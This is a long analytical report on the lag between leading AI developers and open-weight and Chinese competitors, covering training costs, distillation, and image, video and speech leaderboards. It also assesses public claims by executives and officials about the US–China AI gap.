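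OpenAI used 5,376 chip-hours at $8 each, and Karpathy used 24 at about $3 each. The newer chips also have roughly eight times the peak speed, which together with the lower hourly price made computing about 20 times cheaper. The remaining saving of nearly 30-fold comes from better algorithms, better data and fuller use of the chips.

The cost is still falling. By 5 February the *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* showed a run of 2.76 hours, down from 3.04 a week earlier. At the same rental price, the faster run would cost about $66. But these projects share their code, so each new record can start from the last one, while developers trying to match a closed model don't have its code to start from. METR (2026) uses a similar contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to compare the contributions of AI agents with those of people.

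*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a lower original cost for GPT-3, at least $4.6 million, and reports that in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper also gives the figure for GPT-4, which comes from press reports.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B would have cost roughly $1 million to train at DeepSeek V3's cost per operation, based on about 7 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. It scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond, twice GPT-4's score. Alibaba trained it partly on the outputs of larger Qwen models, and the estimate does not include the cost of those models.

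Reaching the current frontier has become more expensive over the same years. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and by autumn 2026 was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times as much. That spending covers research and serving customers as well as training.

### Frontier ability on a home computer

Using a model has also become cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Small models now run on consumer hardware.

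In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data give these lags for the strongest small models of that summer:

| Test | Small model | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 74% | o1 (75%) | 7.3 months |
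| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 82% | o1 (84%) | 7.3 months |
| Intelligence Index | Qwen3 30B (July version) | 53 | o3-mini (55) | 5.9 months |
| Arena | Qwen3 30B (July version) | 1,382 | o1 (1,398) | 7.8 months |

These lags are probably too short for everyday work, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

In 2026, the investor Tunguz reported that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o, then 23 months old. The comparison uses HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, so it shows little about whether the phone model has GPT-4o's general knowledge.

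### Inventing and copying with a tenth of the compute

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods or distil its models. As Epoch AI points out, each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

A shortage of chips may encourage invention, because it gives a laboratory more reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and a failed experiment on a small run wastes less money. But the largest advances of recent years (the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models) came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

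Copying can be fast. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80 on an accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much compute. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

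Still, there is little sign that copying reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten. Epoch AI cites research in which a 10 per cent rise in R&D by technologically similar firms raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 per cent. This suggests that copying brings a modest benefit, although the research didn't measure compute.

### What distillation saves

DeepSeek tested distillation when it released R1. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1:

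| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

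The smallest student kept 86 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH-500 but less than half on GPQA Diamond, which requires much more knowledge. The compute saved by distillation therefore depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained without distillation would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to match the students on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times or more on MATH.

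Distillation itself takes very little compute. The examples contained around 4 billion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. But Alibaba had already used some 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain that student, about as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so a follower still needs the compute to pretrain a strong base model.

The evidence suggests that distillation reduces the resources needed to reproduce a wide range of abilities several-fold. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only 56 per cent of comparisons, though other benchmarks show larger differences.

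Epoch AI gives four reasons why the saving is unlikely to reach tenfold:

- Small students lose abilities, as the R1 table shows.
- Distilled models often do well on the targeted benchmarks and worse elsewhere.
- The leader can keep its best model to itself or to selected customers.
- Reasoning across many kinds of tasks seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning.

The middle two reasons could change, because they concern what the student is tested on and what the leader releases. The need for reinforcement learning is harder to avoid, because the follower has to build the practice tasks and pay for the training runs.

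If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, a threefold saving is worth about 3.4 months and a sixfold saving about 5.5 months. This agrees well with the DeepSeek researchers' forecast, which implied that losing access to American models would add three to six months to the Chinese lag. Both estimates are rough, but they were reached in different ways.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

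Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a rough figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other models' answers | 1.5 billion |
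| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agent work, coding, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use | 130 billion |

Some of the requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

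Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It competes with all three and supports export controls, which it argues these findings justify. It does not object to distillation itself, since laboratories routinely distil their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the case as part of a long dispute over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

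Even if the counts are right, they do not explain why some Chinese companies are closer to the frontier than others. MiniMax made almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested that spring. The counts include only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected, so DeepSeek may have used other models more heavily.

The US government repeated the accusation in a White House memorandum of 23 April, which described distillation by Chinese entities as deliberate and industrial in scale. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the memorandum as part of "a new round of technology controls". The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that in July Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, and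 that the Treasury secretary was considering sanctions. Moonshot did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. The administration still defends "legitimate" distillation and open-weight models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Anthropic released Fable to the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which limits how much Fable could have contributed. Thirty-seven days is long enough to collect a few billion tokens and fine-tune a model, but hardly long enough to pretrain one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

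The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor cybersecurity results may be a sign of distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so training on Claude's answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about such hacking. This is possible, but Kimi K3 was also well behind on FrontierMath, and Anthropic does not block mathematics. Open-weight models tend to do worse on long, difficult tasks, which could explain both results.

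### Why cheaper copying need not shorten the lag

Cheaper training has two effects, which Pilz and colleagues adapt from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given level of ability. The *performance effect* is that every budget, including the leader's, buys a better model. A follower gets closer to the leader only if the access effect outweighs the performance effect.

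Suppose the leader spends $100 million on a model this year and triples its spending every year. The cost of copying any given model falls fourfold a year, and the follower starts with $10 million. The table shows how long it must wait before it can afford a copy of each new model:

| Leader's model | Original cost | Wait if the follower's budget also triples | Wait if it stays at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
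| This year's | $100 million | 11 months | 20 months |
| Next year's | $300 million | 11 months | 29 months |
| The year after's | $900 million | 11 months | 39 months |

Copying gets cheaper at the same rate in both columns, but the lag stays constant in one and grows by more than nine months a year in the other. The calculation is the same as the one for effective compute, but with dollars instead of operations. If distillation made copying three times cheaper for the follower alone, the 11-month lag would drop to about six months and then stay constant.

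If costs fell tenfold a year instead of fourfold, the constant lag would be eight months rather than 11. The gap in ability would be the same, though, because the leader would improve as much in eight months as it would in 11 at the slower rate.

The main exception is when performance reaches a ceiling. Classifiers passed 99 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so the leader gained almost nothing from further spending while everyone else caught up. The same happens on any benchmark that the best models have saturated, but language models continue to differ on new tests.

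Developers can also be delayed for reasons other than money. DeepMind could easily afford to train a model like GPT-3 but still finished its own seven months after OpenAI's paper. The AlphaFold copy took just as long with half the original's compute. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait until it can use the leader's model, then collect the outputs and train on them.

The evidence since 2024 fits a roughly constant lag better than a shrinking one. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell ninefold between mid-2024 and January 2026, but the lag of open-weight models stayed roughly constant on Epoch AI's index. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzes 17 benchmarks, finds that the lag has grown since January 2025. The lag had earlier fallen from at least 25 months for GPT-3 to 14 months for GPT-4, but that probably owes as much to increased effort as to lower costs, since few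 companies were trying to match GPT-3 in 2020.

For someone worried about one particular ability, the cost of a given level of that ability matters more than the lag between developers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported using the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, and that cost can keep falling no matter how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

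## Lags in image, video and speech generation

Cheap training does not seem to be enough to keep followers close to the frontier. Good image and speech models can be very small, which makes them cheap to train, yet the best open-weight image model of autumn 2026 came out about ten months behind the closed frontier. That model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, has 7 billion parameters and runs on a gaming graphics card, as Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. Moonshot's language model Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters but was only three to four and a half months behind.

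### Votes instead of right answers

Generated images and voices usually can't be scored against a correct answer, so evaluators ask people which output they prefer. In Artificial Analysis' arenas, as on Arena, people vote between two outputs made from the same prompt, without knowing which models produced them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, a Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into ratings. This model is the one-parameter formula with a rival model in place of the task.

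An arena has no fixed tasks that a model can fail. Voters notice when a picture shows four objects and the prompt asked for five, but if both pictures get that right, the choice is mostly taste. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which 13 production professionals stopped agreeing on which image was better once the models were good enough. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, though it had no clear advantage over them in direct comparisons.

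Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* shows that people can prefer a voice model that completes fewer tasks. People talk live with two models, for example to book a dental appointment, and vote for the one they prefer. The firm also records whether each model completed the task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has the highest rating (1,046) but completes only 75 per cent of tasks, while SpaceXAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 has a rating of 908 and completes 95 per cent. Based on these ratings, Gemini would be expected to win about 69 per cent of votes against Grok.

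Lags based on votes are also unstable. In June 2026, Nvidia's open-weight image model Cosmos3, released in May, was fifth on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. The oldest model above it was GPT Image 1.5 from December 2025, so the lag was five months. By late September, Cosmos3 had dropped to 48th, below GPT Image 1 from April 2025, so the lag had grown to 13 months.

### Images

OpenAI announced the image model DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and opened it to everyone in September. The British company Stability AI published the weights of its first Stable Diffusion model in August. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October, has a much lower rating than DALL·E 2 (455 against 542), but version 2.1, released in December, has about the same rating (548). Stability AI therefore lagged OpenAI by three months measured from DALL·E 2's general release, or eight months measured from its announcement.

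The next table uses the late-September ratings from Artificial Analysis. It gives only release months, so each lag could be off by almost a month.

| Open-weight model | Released | Rating | First closed model with an equal or higher rating | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 (Playground AI) | February 2024 | 776 | DALL·E 3, September 2023 | 5 months |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (Black Forest Labs) | August 2024 | 841 | Midjourney v6, December 2023 | 8 months |
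| Infinity 8B (ByteDance) | February 2025 | 874 | Midjourney v6, December 2023 | 14 months |
| Qwen Image (Alibaba) | August 2025 | 888 | FLUX.1 [pro], August 2024 | 12 months |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | September 2025 | 944 | GPT Image 1, April 2025 | 5 months |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (Black Forest Labs) | November 2025 | 1,000 | GPT Image 1, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Ideogram 4.0 Quality (Ideogram) | June 2026 | 1,011 | Seedream 4.0, September 2025 | 9 months |
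| Qwen-Image-2.1 (Alibaba) | September 2026 | 1,035 | Nano Banana Pro, November 2025 | 10 months |

The lag averages almost nine months, longer than for language models, and has grown with each new record since autumn 2025. Individual lags are sensitive to small differences in score, though. Ideogram 4.0 scored one point above GPT Image 1. If it had scored two points lower, it would have been 14 months behind instead of nine.

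HunyuanImage 3.0 has a much shorter lag in another arena. In December 2025, an open-weight Tencent model was 3 points behind a Google model in the *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) from LMArena, now called Arena. These were probably HunyuanImage 3.0 and the first Nano Banana, which would put Tencent one month behind rather than five.

Qwen-Image-2.1 was still the best open model in the art category of Arena (2026) on 29 November, a year after Google released Nano Banana Pro. Arena puts it at 86 per cent of the frontier score, but this percentage, like Stanford HAI's 2.7 per cent, depends on an arbitrary zero point. It trails the leader by about 200 points, so the leader should win roughly three in four votes between them. Alibaba says its model beats Google's newer Nano Banana 2 on internal benchmarks, but based on Artificial Analysis' ratings, voters would choose Google's model about 63 per cent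 of the time.

More companies have held first place among closed models in image generation than in language. Midjourney, a small American company, led when Artificial Analysis opened its arena, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. By the September 2026 ratings, Germany's Black Forest Labs took the lead in August 2024, Google that December and OpenAI in April 2025. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, then led for about two months with Seedream 4.0, which it launched on 9 September 2025. Digital Discovery's *AI Image Generators* (2025) also put Seedream 4.0 first in October. Google and OpenAI have alternated in first place since.

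OpenAI's current lead in image generation is unusually long. It released GPT Image 2 in April 2026, and no rival had matched that model by 8 September, when OpenAI replaced it with version 2.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*). The closest challengers were SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 had reached second place on Arena in August (Microsoft AI, 2026, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*). By 29 November, seven months after the release of GPT Image 2, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 was level with that model in Arena's art category.

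Chinese developers fell back after Seedream. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, a closed model from July 2026, was eight months behind. 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company HiDream ranked second in June, based on a little over 4,000 comparisons. By late September, after 13,000 comparisons, the model ranked 28th.

### Video

OpenAI showed clips from its video model Sora in February 2024, and *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* (2025) credits Sora with setting off that year's wave of new models. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou released its model, Kling, in June, and OpenAI released Sora to the public in December. Kuaishou was therefore six months ahead of OpenAI by release date, but four months behind if Sora is dated from its preview. Neither figure is a proper measure of the lag, because outsiders could not test the February version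 of Sora and OpenAI had chosen the clips.

By late 2025, Google's Veo models were first, and the best Chinese model on Arena was 81 points behind. Five months later, two Chinese companies were ahead. These are each company's best ratings in text-to-video, from Arena (2026) in March, Arena in May and an undated Arena table from about September:

| Developer | 6 March 2026 | 12 May 2026 | About September 2026 |
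|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,381 | 1,372 | 1,515 |
| OpenAI | 1,367 | 1,368 | 1,367 |
| Alibaba | 1,347 | 1,435 | 1,494 |
| ByteDance | 1,255 | 1,457 | 1,482 |
| Best model with an open licence | 1,179 | 1,176 | 1,462 |

ByteDance's jump came from Seedance 2.0. The model had barely appeared by mid-February, when Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *Cinematic Sovereignty* counted five Chinese models in the top ten even without it. Alibaba followed in April with HappyHorse-1.0. No American model had matched Seedance 2.0 by 12 May, but a Google model had by about September. So in video, American developers trailed by between two and six months.

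Seedance's record in the video rankings is more mixed than TMTPost's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* suggested in mid-September, when it wrote that Seedance had topped them for half a year. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse tied for clips with sound and HappyHorse 84 points ahead for silent ones. ByteDance launched its successor, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July (ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026)). But Arena's later table has no ByteDance entry in its top five, and those five are too close to rank with confidence.

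Open-weight video models closed most of the gap with the leader between May and about September. The leader's expected share of votes against the best open-weight model fell from 83 per cent to 58 per cent because of one release, H3 by the Chinese company MiniMax. H3's rating is slightly above Seedance 2.0's rating in May, so H3 was probably no more than six months behind.

### Speech

Small specialist companies do best in text-to-speech, where a model reads written text aloud. In November 2025, Inworld was first on Artificial Analysis' ranking, according to its technology partner Modular (2025). Alibaba took first place on 3 June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026). By about August, Simba 3.2, from the reading-app company Speechify, led Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, 2 points ahead of Alibaba's newest model, with Google third. The top nine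 are within 40 points of each other, so the ninth should win 44 per cent of votes against the first. OpenAI's highest entry is 26th and dates from November 2023.

The open-weight lag in text-to-speech has shortened a great deal:

| Open-weight model | Released | First closed model with an equal or higher rating | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokoro 82M | January 2025 | Google's Studio voices, February 2023 | 23 months |
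| Step Audio EditX | February 2026 | MiniMax's Speech-02-HD, March 2025 | 11 months |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | March 2026 | MiniMax's Speech 2.6 HD, October 2025 | 5 months |

The last lag may be an underestimate. The table no longer lists Inworld's leading model of November 2025, which was 44 points above Fish Audio's in an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis ranking. If Inworld released it before October, the lag is longer.

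Google and OpenAI hold the top four places by votes in live voice conversation. No Alibaba model has matched the rating of OpenAI's GPT Realtime from August 2025, which puts Alibaba more than a year behind. But a Chinese model, StepFun's StepAudio 2.5 Realtime, came first on the Big Bench Audio benchmark in May 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Big Bench Audio*. Hugging Face's *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced the benchmark, a set of spoken reasoning questions.

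Combining tests produces another ranking. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 led the speech index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in June, but it ranks seventh by votes. Its slowness may be one reason. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports a delay of 2.33 seconds on the high setting, whereas natural conversation needs less than half a second. However, voters rated the model's faster setting slightly lower.

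A speech specialist can compete in conversation without training its own language model. ElevenLabs, which ranks fifth by votes, connects its own speech recognition and voices to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and completes 90 per cent of tasks.

### Why the order differs from language models

Anthropic, which took first place in language in November 2026, has no model in any of these rankings. Strength in language doesn't necessarily carry over to other media. DeepSeek released an image model, Janus Pro, in the same month as R1, but it is rated below DALL·E 2, which puts it 28 months behind. HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* also found that Janus Pro fell short.

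The small size of many models partly explains why so many companies can compete. Kokoro, for example, has 82 million parameters. But small size doesn't explain short lags, because open-weight image models are also small and yet are further behind than open-weight language models.

Access to video, a popular explanation for the Chinese lead, may be a real advantage, but it can't have been the deciding one. The explanation fits ByteDance and Kuaishou, which run huge video platforms, and Google, which owns YouTube. But ByteDance already had TikTok in March 2026, when its best model was 126 points behind Google's. Black Forest Labs has no such platform and was only 21 points behind by about September.

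Copyright could also have slowed American companies, if they were more reluctant to train on films and television. This is plausible, but the rankings don't directly support it, and Google's return to first place suggests that any such handicap was temporary.

The best-supported explanation is that companies moved computing power to other work, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's top video rating varied by no more than a point from March to about September, while the leading score rose by 134 points. The company closed its Sora app seven months after launch. According to Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026), the app reportedly used $15 million of computing a day and took chips that OpenAI needed elsewhere. Its total revenue of $1.4 million would have paid for little more than two hours of that computing. DoNews' *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026) cites a Chinese broker's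 view that foreign companies in general were shifting resources from video to coding.

ByteDance had more reason to stay. TMTPost reports that in the first half of 2026 Seedance needed almost no sales effort, and that customers could barely negotiate its price.

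## Claims by executives and officials

Executives and officials usually give one figure for a whole country's lead and seldom name the models or tests behind it. Checking such a statement means working out what the speaker was comparing and finding a measurement from about the same time. The table does this for 15 public statements. Unless an entry cites another source, the measured lag is the nearest leading Chinese model's lag on the ECI when it was released.

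| Date | Speaker | Claim | What the speaker compared | Nearest measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba | China possibly two years behind | leading companies | 14 months |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, formerly Google | US two or three years ahead | the two countries' AI | 14 months |
| Early 2025 | David Sacks, White House | US three to six months ahead | R1 and o1 | 4.3 months (Progress Index) |
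| About 1 February 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "less of a lead" than before | OpenAI's future models and rivals' | 4.3 months (Progress Index), down from 14 |
| 8 May 2025 | Altman | US ahead by "not a huge amount of time" | models | 3 to 6 months (Recorded Future) |
| 10 June 2025 | Sacks | China three to six months behind | models | 3.3 months |
| Autumn 2025 | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | DeepSeek "lags far behind" | DeepSeek's and American models | over 3 months in software and cybersecurity (CAISI) |
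| 5 November 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | China "nanoseconds behind" | AI in general | just under 7 months |
| 3 December 2025 | Huang | US about six months ahead | frontier models | 7.5 months |
| 10 January 2026 | Tang Jie, Z.ai | gap may be widening | models, including unreleased ones | 7.5 months, up from 3.3 in July |
| 16 January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | China "a matter of months behind" | models | 5.7 months |
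| January 2026 | Donald Trump | US leading "by a lot" | AI in general | 5.7 months |
| June 2026 | Andrew Strait, AISI | five to seven months | open-weight and leading models | 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity (AISI) |
| 17 July 2026 | Sacks | Kimi K3 "at or near the frontier" | benchmark scores | 1.2 to 5.3 months, depending on the scale |
| Late 2026 | Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser | about six months | American and Chinese AI | 6 months, or 52 days on the Progress Index |

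### Which claims were right

Seven of the statements give a length of time. The two from 2024 were much longer than the 14 months DeepSeek-V2 took to match GPT-4. The five later ones are each within two months of at least one measurement. Huang's figure of six months was slightly too short. Sullivan's figure agrees with the lag on the ECI but is more than three times the lag on the Progress Index.

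The later speakers did better partly because they could draw on measurements, so their statements are not independent evidence of the lag. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks reasons that R1 was comparable to o1, released about four months earlier, and so puts the lead at three to six months. Strait works for AISI, the institute that runs the British tests. Figueiredo (2026) reported Strait's figure in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* some weeks before AISI published its own range.

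Altman forecast that OpenAI would have "less of a lead" when he answered a question about DeepSeek on Reddit. Fortune (2025) quotes him as adding that OpenAI would still produce better models. The forecast of a smaller lead came true, since no later OpenAI record stood for nearly as long as GPT-4's.

Other claims are too vague to disprove. *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Hassabis told CNBC Chinese models were "maybe" only a matter of months behind, which would fit any lag from two to eleven months. Huang's "nanoseconds" is a figure of speech, but if he meant that the two countries' models were practically level, he was wrong by more than half a year.

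Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "far behind" referred to a gap in scores, not in time. GovConExec reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. The description was fair for cybersecurity, which Lutnick singled out in the post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, but not for mathematics, where DeepSeek V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4.

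### Models, chips and adoption

At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked four executives whether America or China was winning, and how close China was. In the transcript from Tech Policy Press, the four answers concern four different things:

- Altman talked about models.
- Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, answered "in the realm of chips". Su put America ahead but warned that a country can get a lot done without the best ones.
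- Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which operates data centres, thought America was ahead in infrastructure but would struggle to get permits and power for large projects.
- Brad Smith of Microsoft saw a narrow American lead and expected the winner to be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts.

Only Altman's answer can be compared with a lag between models. It fits an estimate made that month by the security firm Recorded Future (2025), which used public Elo ratings to put Chinese models about three to six months behind. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi complained that the participants presented China as far more competitive than it was. Altman's answer was reasonable, though the complaint may be true of the hearing as a whole.

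A month later, Sacks said at an Amazon event that China was "not years and years behind us in AI" but three to six months behind, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House then clarified that Sacks had meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. Claims of "months behind" and "years behind" can therefore both be true if one refers to models and the other to chips. Lutnick has also called China far behind in chip production, which Zuhair's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says China Is Far Behind* attributes to export controls. Trump's "by a lot" is easier to defend for chips than for models.

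Huang gave the fullest breakdown, at an event held by a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The transcript, CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), divides AI into five layers:

| Layer | Huang's assessment |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much |
| Chips | America is several generations ahead |
| Infrastructure | China builds much faster; an American data centre takes about three years |
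| Models | America is about six months ahead at the frontier, but China is "way ahead" on open source |
| Applications | America could fall behind, because far fewer Americans than Chinese expect AI to do more good than harm |

Four weeks earlier, Huang had told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". At the think tank, he complained that the headline had left out his caveats. He based his prediction mostly on cheap energy and light regulation rather than on the quality of Chinese models, so it doesn't contradict the six-month estimate. But combining the five layers into one lead requires deciding how much each matters.

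Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, said the gap might be widening because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Outsiders cannot test those models, so there is still no measurement that could show whether Tang is right about them. For released models, the lag measured by the ECI had more than doubled between July and December 2025, which supported Tang's claim at the time. The lag shrank when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, after Tang had spoken. In April, Epoch AI quoted Tang's warning but judged that the capability gap had changed little over the years.

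### What the speakers stood to gain

Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, but the US and Chinese governments were both blocking those sales when its CEO, Jensen Huang, spoke in December 2025. Huang argued that American chipmakers' absence from China had not set the country's AI industry back and had left the market to Nvidia's competitor Huawei. A short Chinese lag would support that argument, and Nolan (2025) notes in Fortune that Huang may have a vested interest.

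In July 2026, Huang called Chinese models "excellent" and said American companies should be free to use them, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (Axios, 2026). This put him at odds with OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy Nvidia's chips and, Axios reported, were among those lobbying to shut Chinese models out. But Nvidia also stands to gain from the spread of open-weight models, because companies that run them themselves need chips.

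American laboratories can use a short lead to argue for different policies. Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and asked for data centres to be built faster. Amodei argued for tighter export controls in a January 2025 essay.

Sacks has cited the same threat to argue against regulation since 2025. After the release of Kimi K3, he called the result "concerning" and wrote "This is how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. Later, as Washington debated restrictions on foreign models and 179 start-ups protested, Sacks said that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop", TechCentral.ie reports. The two statements are hard to reconcile as judgements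 of Kimi K3, but they are consistent as policy because the first opposes new rules for American developers and the second opposes restrictions on Chinese models.

Lutnick's department administers the chip controls and oversees CAISI, whose evaluation he presented as an achievement of Trump's AI Action Plan. Officials in that position can influence which measurements the public sees. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick that CAISI's new head had been forced out after four days and that the centre had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Neither writer suggests that anyone altered a score.

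Chinese developers have reasons both to understate and to overstate how far behind they are. Customers and investors prefer a company that has almost caught up, but a long lag strengthens a request for more chips or state support.

### Statements against interest

A statement that could lose the speaker money or influence deserves more weight, because self-interest is a poor explanation for it. In his Reddit answer, for example, Altman was telling the investors OpenAI depends on that its lead would shrink. The Senate testimony was similar in content and accurate, but it is weaker evidence because it also helped the case for lighter regulation.

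Tang spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference that Z.ai hosted with Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Z.ai had just listed its shares. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that at the same event Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years (by 2029 to 2031) at less than 20 per cent.

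Both men were criticizing their own products, which makes their claims more believable than the same claims from a rival. But the speakers also blamed limited computing capacity and American export controls, and estimated that American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger. Any Chinese officials or investors in the audience might have taken this as a reason to spend more, so the warnings were not entirely against the speakers' interest.

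### How claims change as people repeat them

Sacks first estimated a lead of three to six months when comparing two models, but by June 2025 he was applying the same range to China as a whole. When Trump claimed that the United States was leading China by a lot, PolitiFact replied that the American lead "isn't cozy" and cited Sacks' June figure among its evidence. In mid-January 2026, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was nine months old, so PolitiFact was right that the lead was a matter of months, but Sacks' range was out of date.

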